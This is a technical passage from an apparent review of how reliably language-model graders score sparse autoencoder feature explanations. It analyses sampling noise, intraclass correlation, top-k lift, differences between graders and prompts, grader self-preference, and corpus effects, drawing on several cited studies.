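Independent sampling would have moved an average over about 240 features by only about 0.02, and it would be unlikely to produce nearly the same sequence in two unrelated models. All features in a draw probably had something in common, perhaps a random seed. With the offsets in the Pythia row, the formula of Liljequist and colleagues limits the one-way ICC to about 0.52, even if the differences between features were exactly the same in all five draws.

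So the slightly negative estimates for simulation don't establish van der Ben and colleagues' claim that the rankings were "less consistent than chance". The rankings still seem to have been poor, since removing the offset with the same formula gives a consistency ICC of roughly 0.1 for Pythia.

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent. Even at 0.8, which counts as good, the standard deviation of the noise is half that of the true scores.

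### The noise in one feature's score

How low an ICC should one expect from sampling alone? Suppose that a grader's true accuracy on a feature is 0.8, meaning that with this explanation it would be right on 80% of an unlimited supply of texts. On 20 texts, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.089$$

The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.089, or about 0.13. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of a difference of 0.2 or more is about 16%. In a study of 250 such features, the scores of around 40 would differ by at least that much between two runs, even with the same features, explanations and grader.

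The effect on the ICC depends on how much the features really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, the ICC is

$$\frac{0.12^2}{0.12^2 + 0.089^2} = \frac{0.0144}{0.0224} \approx 0.64$$

Here are the values for the numbers of texts that different studies use, and for a narrower spread of true scores:

| Texts per feature | Standard error | ICC, spread 0.12 | ICC, spread 0.05 |
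|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.107 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The same grader, with the same 20 texts per feature, looks moderately reliable when the features vary widely and very unreliable when they are similar. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy or that the features hardly differ, so it helps to report the spread of scores alongside the ICC.

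The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent of each other and that the grader is equally accurate on activating and non-activating texts. It also assumes that both runs use the same explanation and the same grader, with only the texts being new. For all features, it uses the noise at an accuracy of 0.8. Allowing for the features' different accuracies only changes 0.64 to 0.66.

The other assumptions can matter more. If the grader rejects every non-activating text and recognises 60% of the activating ones, its accuracy is still 0.8, but with ten texts of each kind the standard error falls from 0.089 to 0.077. But a pipeline that writes a new explanation for each run adds variation that the calculation leaves out.

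Detection scores can vary less than the binomial calculation implies. In the first of the five draws on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found an average detection score of 0.611, with a standard deviation across features of only 0.053. At that accuracy, noise in 20 independent verdicts would produce a standard deviation of 0.109, even if the features did not really differ. The figure would still be about 0.066 if the grader never accepted a non-activating text. The verdicts on one feature's texts were therefore probably not independent. A grader that sees several texts together and tends to accept a similar number each time would produce this smaller spread. The binomial figures are best treated as a rough guide, and measuring the noise of a particular pipeline requires repeated runs.

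### Perfect agreement with a correlation of 0.64

Noise also limits how well two graders can correlate. Suppose two graders would give every feature the same score on an unlimited supply of texts, but each judges its own 20 texts. Their observed scores then have only the true differences between features in common. If the true scores have a spread of 0.12, the correlation is again 0.0144/0.0224, or 0.64. A reader who saw only this number might wrongly conclude that the graders have different standards.

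The general rule is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. If both are 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.50 would point to a true one of about 0.78.

The rule can also show that noise alone is unlikely to explain a low correlation, such as the 0.44 between simulation and detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison of metrics. With 200 texts per feature and a spread of 0.12 in the true scores, the reliability of detection is about 0.95. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.44, the reliability of simulation would have to be about 0.2, which is possible but would mean that simulation scores were mostly noise.

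If both graders instead judge the same texts, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so part of the noise is shared and increases the correlation. If half of the noise variance is shared, the correlation in the example rises from 0.64 to (0.0144 + 0.004)/0.0224, or 0.82. If all of it is shared, the correlation is 1.

Giving both graders the same texts is the better way to isolate the effect of the grader, because differences in the texts can't then cause differences in the scores. But a high correlation on shared texts doesn't show that either score would repeat on new texts. Two copies of a deterministic grader would agree on every text and still have an ICC of 0.64 across fresh samples.

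### Lists of the best features

Researchers who want to steer a model or study a circuit often need only the features at the top of the list. For two lists of the $k$ best features, the Jaccard index divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Top-k lift divides this by the value expected for random lists, which for $N$ features is

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

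With 250 features and lists of ten, $J_{\text{chance}}$ is 10/490, or about 0.020. Two lists with one feature in common contain 19 different features, so their Jaccard index is 1/19, or about 0.053, and the lift is

$$\frac{1/19}{10/490} \approx 2.6$$

Two lists with no shared features would have a lift of 0. One shared feature would give 2.6, two would give 5.4, and identical lists would give 49. A single pair of lists therefore cannot have a lift between 0 and 2.6.

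This makes small lifts hard to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest 2 as the pass mark, which a single shared feature is enough to exceed. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share at least one feature about 34% of the time, so a single comparison would pass by chance about that often. Averaging over many pairs of runs makes the measure less coarse. Five draws give ten pairs, although the pairs aren't independent because each draw appears in four of them. A comparison of two explainers gives only one pair, and the lift of 2.56 that van der Ben and colleagues report for detection in that comparison on Pythia-160M corresponds to a single shared feature.

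Lift can also be far below its maximum even when true scores agree perfectly. If scores are normally distributed and the ICC is 0.64, two lists of ten from 250 features will share about three features on average. At an ICC of 0.24, they will share about one.

Ties add to the problem. With ten activating and ten non-activating texts, detection scores based on yes-or-no verdicts move in steps of 0.05, so many features get the same score. The cut-off for the top ten is then likely to fall among tied features, and an arbitrary detail such as their order in a file may decide which of them are included.

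### Averages over many features

Benchmarks avoid much of this noise by averaging. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 and the noise has one of 0.089, a single observed score has a standard deviation of about 0.15. For an average over 1,000 randomly chosen features, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2 + 0.089^2}{1000}} \approx 0.005$$

If every run uses the same 1,000 features, the real differences between features no longer contribute to the standard error, which falls to 0.089/√1000, or about 0.003. These figures are close to the 0.004 and 0.002 that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured for one SAE.

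The average is this steady because scores that are too high for some features offset scores that are too low for others. It would be just as steady if the ICC were zero and the ranking of the features were pure noise, so a benchmark average that repeats to two decimal places is no evidence that any one feature's score is reliable.

Comparing two dictionaries requires a larger margin, because both averages are noisy. If the standard deviation of one run's average is known, the difference between two single runs must exceed about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) times that standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5% level. Chanin estimated the standard deviation from only five runs and raised the multiplier to 3.9 to account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

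Averaging removes only errors that are independent between features. A harsher grader or a stricter prompt can lower all 1,000 scores together, and adding more features doesn't correct that. This is why the simulation averages in the five draws differed by as much as 0.65. A standard error calculated only from the variation between features would have missed nearly all of that difference, because researchers can detect an error common to a whole run only by repeating the run.

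## How far do scores change when only the grader changes?

In the narrowest kind of disagreement, only the grading model or its instructions change, while the features, explanations and texts stay the same. Any difference in scores then comes from the grader or from chance variation in its answers. Few studies make this comparison. Many change the explainer instead, as van der Ben and colleagues did, but then the grader is scoring different explanations. Comparing scores between papers doesn't isolate the grader either, because papers with different graders usually also use different texts and prompts.

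### Similar distributions

Paulo and colleagues had three models grade the same explanations. The table gives the median score, with the range of the middle half of the scores in brackets:

| Metric | Llama 3.1 8b | Llama 3.1 70b | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
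| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

The two larger models gave similar score distributions in fuzzing and detection, but Claude scored higher in simulation, the most demanding of the three tasks. The smallest model scored lower on all three tasks. Its median fuzzing score was 0.20 above chance, compared with 0.26 for the other two.

Paulo and colleagues saw the similarity mainly as a reason to save money. They estimate that detection costs about nine times as much with Claude as with Llama 70b, so a researcher who only wants the score distribution has little reason to pay for Claude.

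Claude's detection scores are more spread out than Llama 70b's. The middle half of Claude's scores spans 0.29, compared with 0.22 for Llama's. Keeping only features with a detection score of at least 0.60 would discard at least a quarter of them if Claude is the grader and at most a quarter if Llama is.

The results for Llama 8b need some caution. Paulo and colleagues also separately compared explainers, and the Llama 8b row in that comparison has identical medians and ranges for fuzzing and detection. All six numbers would be unlikely to match if one experiment changed the explainer and the other changed the grader. Both rows may come from the same run, in which case it isn't clear that the small model graded the same explanations as the large ones.

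A bigger limitation is that similar distributions don't show that two graders agree about any particular feature. A grader could hand out the same set of scores to different features and leave the median and range unchanged. Llama 70b's fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.14, if they follow a normal distribution. Suppose a second grader has exactly the same distribution. The typical gap between the two scores for one feature then depends on how well the graders correlate:

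| Correlation between graders | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.20 |

All three cases would produce the same medians and ranges.

Indirect evidence suggests that Claude and Llama ranked some features differently, at least in simulation. When Claude replaced Llama as the simulation grader, the Spearman correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the correlations with the other metrics rose by similar amounts. A uniformly more generous grader would have left these rank correlations unchanged. But we can infer very little about how much the order changed, because the two fuzzing correlations are mathematically compatible with any correlation between the two graders from about 0.04 to almost 1.

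### Agreement on single features

Paulo and Belrose provide the most direct evidence on single features, although their test is intruder detection, in which the grader looks for the odd text out without reading any explanation. Five models took this test on 56 features of SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each grader saw 100 prompts per feature, and the table shows how its accuracy on the 56 features correlates with that of the others:

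| | Llama 3.1 70b | QwQ 32b | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.89 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 |

The four larger models' scores agree well, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91. The differences among these correlations are too small to interpret with only 56 features. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.76 to 0.91 for a correlation of 0.85, and about 0.85 to 0.95 for one of 0.91.

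Chance could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose the average accuracy is 60%, the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.20, and each model gets its own random prompts. With 100 prompts, a feature's score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the scores from two models with identical abilities would correlate at only about 0.94. Correcting for this raises the observed correlations to between 0.90 and 0.96. If all the models saw the same prompts, the correction would be smaller.

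Llama 8b correlates with the other graders at only 0.58 to 0.65, but much of this disagreement may come from its inability to do the task rather than from different grading standards. Its average accuracy was 27%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, so its scores can't have differed much between features except by chance. If its true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.06, the reliability of its scores would be about 0.65, and noise alone would limit its correlation with a larger model to about 0.78. The observed correlations are lower, so the small model probably also does poorly on different features than the larger models do.

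It's unclear how far these results carry over to detection and fuzzing. Intruder detection removes one likely source of disagreement, the interpretation of vague explanations. For example, one model may take "words indicating movement" to include "close down" while another doesn't. On the other hand, an explanation might help weaker models by telling them what to look for. The correlations also depend on the number of prompts per feature. Under the same assumptions, using 20 prompts instead of 100 would lower the correlations among the larger models to roughly 0.69 to 0.74.

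### Agreement on single texts

Puri and colleagues compared graders on individual texts. In FADE, the grader rates from 0 to 2 how clearly a text expresses the concept in an explanation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the baseline and had five other models rate the same texts, using Neuronpedia's explanations for features of Gemma 2 2b. The table shows how often each model gave the same rating as GPT-4o, in percent:

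| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts GPT-4o rated 0 | 63.8 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| Texts GPT-4o rated 1 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Texts GPT-4o rated 2 | 20.9 | 70.3 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 79.3 |
| Usable replies | 8.8 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

The figures in the last row are probably the share of replies in the required format. The paper describes them as the share of texts classified correctly, but that can't be right for the smallest model, whose figure is 8.8% even though it matches GPT-4o far more often than that.

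Puri and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models give better evaluations. The trend holds within the Llama family, except at the middle rating, but GPT-4o mini fits it less well. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o best on texts without the concept, but did worse than Llama 8B on texts that clearly express the concept. The comparison also treats GPT-4o as correct, so a model that disagrees with GPT-4o loses points even when GPT-4o is wrong.

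Graders disagree most about the middle rating, 1. Even GPT-4o mini gave a 1 to fewer than half of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 1. FADE excludes texts rated 1 when it computes purity, but that only partly solves the problem, because graders disagree about which texts to exclude.

An overall percentage would hide much of this. GPT-4o gave a score of 0 to about 243,000 texts, 1 to 25,000 and 2 to 20,000. Weighting the agreement rates by these counts gives overall agreement of 88% for GPT-4o mini and 84% for Llama 70B. A useless grader that always answered 0 would match GPT-4o on about 84.5% of the texts, slightly more than Llama 70B does.

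The errors also go in different directions. GPT-4o mini gave a lower rating to about a fifth of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 2, meaning clear examples. Llama 70B also rated nearly all of those texts 2, but it gave a higher rating to 11% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 0. Texts rated 0 are so common that this 11% is about 27,000 texts, more than GPT-4o rated 2 in total. If Llama rated a third of the 27,000 texts 2 and the rest 1, those 9,000 or so would make up about a third of its clear examples, leaving aside the texts that GPT-4o rated 1.

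The choice of grader matters especially for purity, which uses the grader's ratings as the ground truth. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 70B could change a feature's purity even if its activations, its explanation and the texts stayed the same. Puri and colleagues report how closely the graders' ratings agree, but not how much purity changes with the grader.

### The grader's instructions

The same model can grade more strictly or more leniently depending on its prompt. FADE's rating prompt includes instructions to give "conservative ratings" and to choose the lower rating when in doubt. Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt has no such rule, so the handling of doubtful cases depends on the grader.

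An invented example shows how much one sentence can matter. A grader judges ten activating and ten non-activating texts for each of two features, and privately sorts them by how well they fit the explanation:

| | Activating: clear / doubtful / no fit | Non-activating: clear / doubtful / no fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 6 / 3 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Feature Q | 9 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 4 |

If the prompt tells the grader to accept doubtful texts, the balanced accuracies are

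$$P: \frac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, \qquad Q: \frac{1}{2}(1.0 + 0.4) = 0.70$$

If the prompt tells it to reject them, they become

$$P: \frac{1}{2}(0.6 + 1.0) = 0.80, \qquad Q: \frac{1}{2}(0.9 + 1.0) = 0.95$$

Changing the prompt reverses which feature, P or Q, is better explained, although the grader's assessment of the texts is the same. The average score over both features also rises, from 0.775 to 0.875. So researchers can't always correct for a change in strictness by subtracting a constant, because its effect on a feature's score depends on whether the doubtful texts are mostly activating or non-activating.

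Asking for a graded answer reduces this problem. If the grader gives the three levels in the example as ratings, the AUC is 0.91 for P and 0.97 for Q, regardless of where the grader would have drawn the line between yes and no. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that the grader assigns to its answers for a similar purpose. Chen tested a grader called Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text.

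How often such reversals happen with real features is an open question, because neither Paulo and colleagues nor Puri and colleagues report a test that changes only the grader's instructions. In FADE, Puri and colleagues varied the explainer's prompt, so the explanations changed too. Average purity rose from 0.70 with no worked examples in the prompt to 0.73 with 20. It was also slightly higher when the prompt showed activation strengths as numbers (0.72) than when it put brackets around the active words (0.69).

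### Models that grade their own explanations

In many pipelines, including that of Paulo and colleagues, the same model writes the explanations and grades them. Language models can favor their own writing when they judge other kinds of text, so the scores from these pipelines may be inflated.

In detection, a model's preference for its own style wouldn't raise the score directly, because the recorded activations determine the correct answers. An explanation could still earn a higher score with the model that wrote it than with another grader, if that model understands a vague phrase the way it meant it. Whether to call this a bias depends on who will use the explanation. A model's preference for its own style is a more direct risk when the grader rates the explanation itself.

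Measuring self-preference requires two explainers, A and B, and has each of them grade both sets of explanations. If $s_{AB}$ is the average score for explanations by A with B as the grader, the self-preference is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})\right]$$

A model doesn't get a higher value from this formula by writing better explanations or grading more leniently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had each of two models grade only the other's explanations, which avoids self-preference but leaves no way to measure it.

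Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, report all four numbers for a related task. Their agents explain circuits, which are small groups of components that together carry out a task inside a model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each compared the explanations with reference answers. One score concerns the description of single components, and the other is the share of 84 circuits whose overall task the agent identified correctly:

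| Grader | Components, by GPT-5.4 | Components, by Gemini | Overall task, by GPT-5.4 | Overall task, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For the overall task, the formula gives a self-preference of 0.055, or between four and five circuits. For the components, it gives −0.015, a very slight preference for the other model's work. Khan and colleagues conclude that graders have no consistent preference for their own family. The difference in leniency is clearer, with Gemini rating the component descriptions 0.07 to 0.10 higher, including those by GPT-5.4. However, the graders had the correct answers, which leaves less room for a preference than judging an SAE feature without a reference.

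For SAE features, the evidence is only indirect. Paulo and colleagues compared explainers, apparently with Llama 70b as the grader throughout. Llama's explanations got median scores of 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, and Claude's got 0.75 in both. On the embedding metric, which relies on a different model, Claude's explanations scored higher, at 0.70 to Llama's 0.67. Llama may have scored its own explanations a few hundredths too high, but the embedding metric also measures something different, so the comparison suggests at most that any self-preference was small.

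Revising explanations until they score well can select ones that happen to suit the particular grader, even if that grader is not biased toward its own writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes explanations, grades them and revises them for up to ten rounds. To check for this problem, they had GPT-5.6-Sol regrade the final explanations for 250 features of Gemma 2 2b, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the first grader's scores.

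The two graders agreed on whether an explanation passed in 87.1% of cases for one score and 80.4% for another. The first score measures whether an explanation matches the words that become more likely when researchers amplify the feature. The second rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation connects what activates the feature with its effect on the output, with 4 as the pass mark. Neither score measures how well an explanation predicts activations.

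How good this agreement is depends on how many explanations passed. If both graders passed half of them, Cohen's kappa would be 0.74 for the first score and 0.61 for the second. If both passed 80%, which is plausible after ten rounds of revision, kappa would fall to 0.60 and 0.39. The choice of grader changed about one in five decisions on the second score, even though both graders were recent models and saw identical evidence.

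### Grading the same texts twice

A disagreement between two graders is hard to interpret without knowing how often a single grader gives the same input different scores on different runs. The comparisons of SAE graders above don't measure this. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) cites earlier audits which found that judges of other kinds of text sometimes do this.

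Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. Khan and colleagues ran their agents three times on the same 31 circuits at this setting. The share of tasks that the agents identified correctly had a standard deviation across runs of 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A grader that only returns a list of ones and zeros may well be more stable, because these agents wrote new explanations each time and small differences can build up over many steps.

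A rough calculation shows how much an unstable grader could matter. Suppose that a detection test has 20 texts, and that the grader always gives the same answer on 16 of them but answers the other four at random. The standard deviation of its score across runs is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{20} = 0.05$$

and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.07. A comparison of two graders on these texts could easily show a gap of 0.1 for one feature even if the second grader were an exact copy of the first. With 200 texts and the same share of doubtful cases, the standard deviation of one score would fall to about 0.016.

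### How old the evidence is

Most published evidence on swapping graders for SAE features comes from models released in 2024 or early 2025, such as Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There seems to be no published measurement of how well two models from 2026 agree, feature by feature, when they predict activations from the same explanations.

Newer graders might agree more closely, since the weakest models account for the largest disagreements in the results of Paulo and Belrose and of Puri and colleagues. But more capable models might still disagree about borderline texts. How a grader treats these texts depends partly on its instructions, and some explanations are too vague to determine whether a text fits.

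The older results still matter because researchers still use the older graders. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 100 features from each of several SAE designs on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own design averaged 4.44 and the next best 4.25. They compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings, both on single features and on overall distributions, which is more than many papers do, but they didn't rank the designs again with a second model. If another grader scored every design lower by the same amount, the gap of 0.19 would stay the same. If it gave lower scores to the kinds of features that one design produces more often, the gap could shrink or grow.

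## How far do scores change when examples, corpus or wording change?

Even with a single grader, a feature's score can change when the rest of the pipeline changes. The main evidence comes from van der Ben and colleagues, who kept Gemini Flash as the grader and varied five other things separately:

| What they varied | Versions | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code | Explanations and test texts |
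| Draw | Five random selections of ten texts | Explanations and test texts |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini | Explanations |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases | Only the phrasing |
| SAE architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU | The features themselves |

BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, here 160 per token on average. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must also reconstruct the model's activations on their own. ReLU SAEs are the standard kind.

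Van der Ben and colleagues ran the experiments on one layer each of Pythia-160M, a small English model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They scored every condition with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They aimed for 250 features per condition, but the actual number ranged from 100 to 267.

Each corpus sample had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used. Rare features seldom fire in a sample this small, so van der Ben and colleagues had to pick 2,000 features at random from the Apertus SAE to get about 250 active ones. The results therefore describe features that fire fairly often.

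### Old texts and new texts

Scores were fairly reliable when the test texts stayed the same, and unreliable when they changed. The detection results for Pythia show this most clearly:

| What changed | Same test texts? | Similarity of the explanations | ICC of detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | No | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Explainer | Yes | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Wording | Yes | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Similarity is the average cosine similarity between two explanations of the same feature, computed with a small embedding model. Explanations from two explainers were less similar than explanations from one explainer across two draws, yet the scores agreed far better across explainers than across draws. The pattern was even stronger on Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07 across draws and 0.85 across explainers.

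The ICC across draws was close to zero or negative for simulation and purity in both models. Simulation was very reliable across wordings, with an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. Fuzzing was the exception, at only 0.24 and 0.27.

The lists of the ten best features mostly follow the same pattern. On Pythia, the top-k lifts imply that lists made with different wordings share nine features for detection and purity, seven for simulation and three for fuzzing. Lists from two different draws shared less than one feature on average for simulation, detection and purity.

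The two explainers' detection lists for Pythia shared only one feature, despite the ICC of 0.75. Fuzzing had the highest lift across draws, 6.2 on Pythia and 4.5 on Apertus, although van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable in all conditions.

Tied scores may explain both the overlap and the differences between lists. If the program breaks ties by feature number, the same features can make the list in every draw even though others have the same score. If small changes in score reorder a large group of tied features, two lists can differ even though the scores mostly agree.

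### What a new draw changes

In the other experiments, the explainer saw a feature's ten most strongly activating texts. In the draw experiment, it saw ten texts picked at random from the top 100. A new draw therefore led to a new explanation, and the grader also judged that explanation on new texts. Write $E_1$ and $T_1$ for the explanation and test texts of one draw, $E_2$ and $T_2$ for those of another, and $s(E, T)$ for the score. Then

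$$s(E_2, T_2) - s(E_1, T_1) = \big[s(E_2, T_2) - s(E_1, T_2)\big] + \big[s(E_1, T_2) - s(E_1, T_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the explanation and the second is the effect of the texts. Separating them requires scoring each explanation on the other draw's texts too. The experiment scored each explanation only on its own draw's texts, so it measures only the sum of the two effects.

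One example in the appendix nearly separates the effect of the test texts from the effect of the explanations. Feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE got almost the same explanation in all five draws, describing algebraic equations and variable assignments. Three of the printed explanations are identical, but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts and not from the explanations.

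But much of the change in this feature's score was common to the whole run:

| Simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2208 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Average of all features | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The feature's score was within 0.1 of the average in every one of the five draws except draw 1, so the example mostly reflects the offsets between whole runs.

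The average of −0.12 in draw 4 is also suspicious, because uninformative predictions would average about 0 and the gap is too large to be chance. Something about the run must have made the predictions systematically wrong. Purity shifted similarly in both models, falling from about 0.6 in draw 1 to about 0.3 in draw 4.

The pool of 100 texts may be part of the problem. In the corpus experiment, only 143 of 258 Pythia features had at least ten activating texts in the Pile sample. If the draw experiment used similar features, many of them can't have had 100 activating texts. Their pools would then have been so small that the draws overlapped, or would have included texts on which the feature barely fired. The second possibility would help explain why simulation scores on Pythia averaged only 0.19 over the five draws, compared with about 0.7 when the pipeline used the ten strongest texts.

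### Few items and coarse scores

The average detection score on Pythia, by contrast, stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, so a common shift between runs can't explain the low ICC of 0.18. The small number of items probably explains much of it.

The appendix lists 31 detection scores for seven example features, and every one is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. The fuzzing scores for the same features take only three values, from 0.50 to 0.60. If these examples are typical, changing one or two of the grader's verdicts could move a feature past a large share of the other features.

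These detection scores are also surprisingly low, given that the texts are full of algebra and the explanation mentions algebraic equations. A score of 0.65 means that, if the grader rejected all ten random texts, it recognised only three of the ten activating ones. The prompts that van der Ben and colleagues print contain no worked examples, whereas those of Paulo and colleagues include several. The lack of examples may have made the grader too strict. Whatever the cause, a test that barely separates good explanations from bad ones will rank features inconsistently.

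A theoretical result gives an idea of how little 20 items can guarantee. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error of an explanation's score when researchers estimate it from $n$ random examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

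For $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is 0.30 with 20 examples and 0.10 with 200. For the AUC, with equal numbers of both kinds of example, the corresponding limits are 0.61 and 0.19. The useful range of the AUC runs from 0.5 to 1, so a limit of 0.61 guarantees almost nothing. These limits describe the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. Yan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data and worked with image models, but their framework also covers SAE features.

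A small number of texts should affect simulation less, because each text contains many tokens. But if the code of van der Ben and colleagues followed their printed prompt, which uses one number per text, each score was a correlation over perhaps 20 values instead of 640. At a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.17 with 20 values and 0.03 with 640 independent values, although neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The near-zero ICC for simulation may therefore be weak evidence about the original token-level method.

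### Why similar explanations can get different scores

Van der Ben and colleagues show that checking whether two explanations are similar can't replace repeated scoring, although it takes little compute. A score depends on the explanation, the test texts and the grader's verdicts, while a similarity check compares only the explanations. Feature 2208, for example, kept the same explanation while its texts changed.

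Even on the same texts, a small difference in wording can matter if it changes the meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) builds pairs of explanations that differ in which of two situations they say activates an artificial feature more strongly. Both describe the same trigger in the same form and at about the same length, and both correctly say when the feature is active. An embedding model would probably rate them as very similar. Detection tests only whether the feature fires, so it can't distinguish them, but a test of predicted activation strength could score the correct one higher.

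The similarity values themselves are also hard to read. Explanations of the same feature from different corpora had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as high. But one Apertus feature had a value of 0.84 with these four explanations:

- headings, titles or introductory sections (the Pile)
- physical properties or processes of objects (C4)
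- attribution of statements or beliefs (Wikipedia)
- assembly language code (GitHub)

These have almost nothing in common. Unrelated explanations can therefore have a similarity of 0.84 under this embedding model, and the corpus averages don't show that the explanations stayed the same. The argument against relying on similarity is stronger for draws, where some explanations were identical.

Other methods compare the content of explanations more directly. Yan and colleagues resample the dataset 100 times, choose the best label for a neuron each time, and count how often they choose each label. In an image model, the labelling method NetDissect was more stable than CLIP-Dissect. Counting is easy there because both methods choose from a fixed list of labels.

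Comparing free-text explanations takes an extra step. *DECODE* (2026) has three models explain each feature of a Gemma 2 9b SAE, splits the explanations into phrases, and groups phrases with similar content. Phrases from only one explainer indicate where the explainers disagree. It also keeps all nine scores, three for each explainer, instead of reducing them to one. The method doesn't replace scoring on new texts, for the reason that feature 2208 illustrates.

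### Changing the corpus

A score can change with the corpus for a good reason. Feature 7223 of the Pythia SAE led to explanations about bacteria, diseases and infections on three corpora, and about computer viruses on GitHub code. All four scored well in simulation, from 0.69 to 0.88. The feature may respond to a broad idea of viruses and infection, with each corpus containing a different part of it. If so, an explanation about bacteria is right for the Pile but incomplete for code, and should score lower on code.

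Other features are harder to interpret. Feature 3070 seemed to concern descriptions of products and services on the Pile, but "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The feature may behave differently on the two corpora, or the explainer may have found a pattern in ten texts that doesn't hold more widely.

Researchers knew about this second possibility before SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one corpus were questions about the meaning of songs. In another they described historical events with dates, and in a third they described people taking out documents or other objects. Each set looked like clear evidence for a different explanation.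 Across four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. A clear pattern in the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning. For most pairs of corpora, the ranges of the ten highest activations didn't overlap, so the top ten texts can have very strong activations in one corpus and only moderate ones in another.

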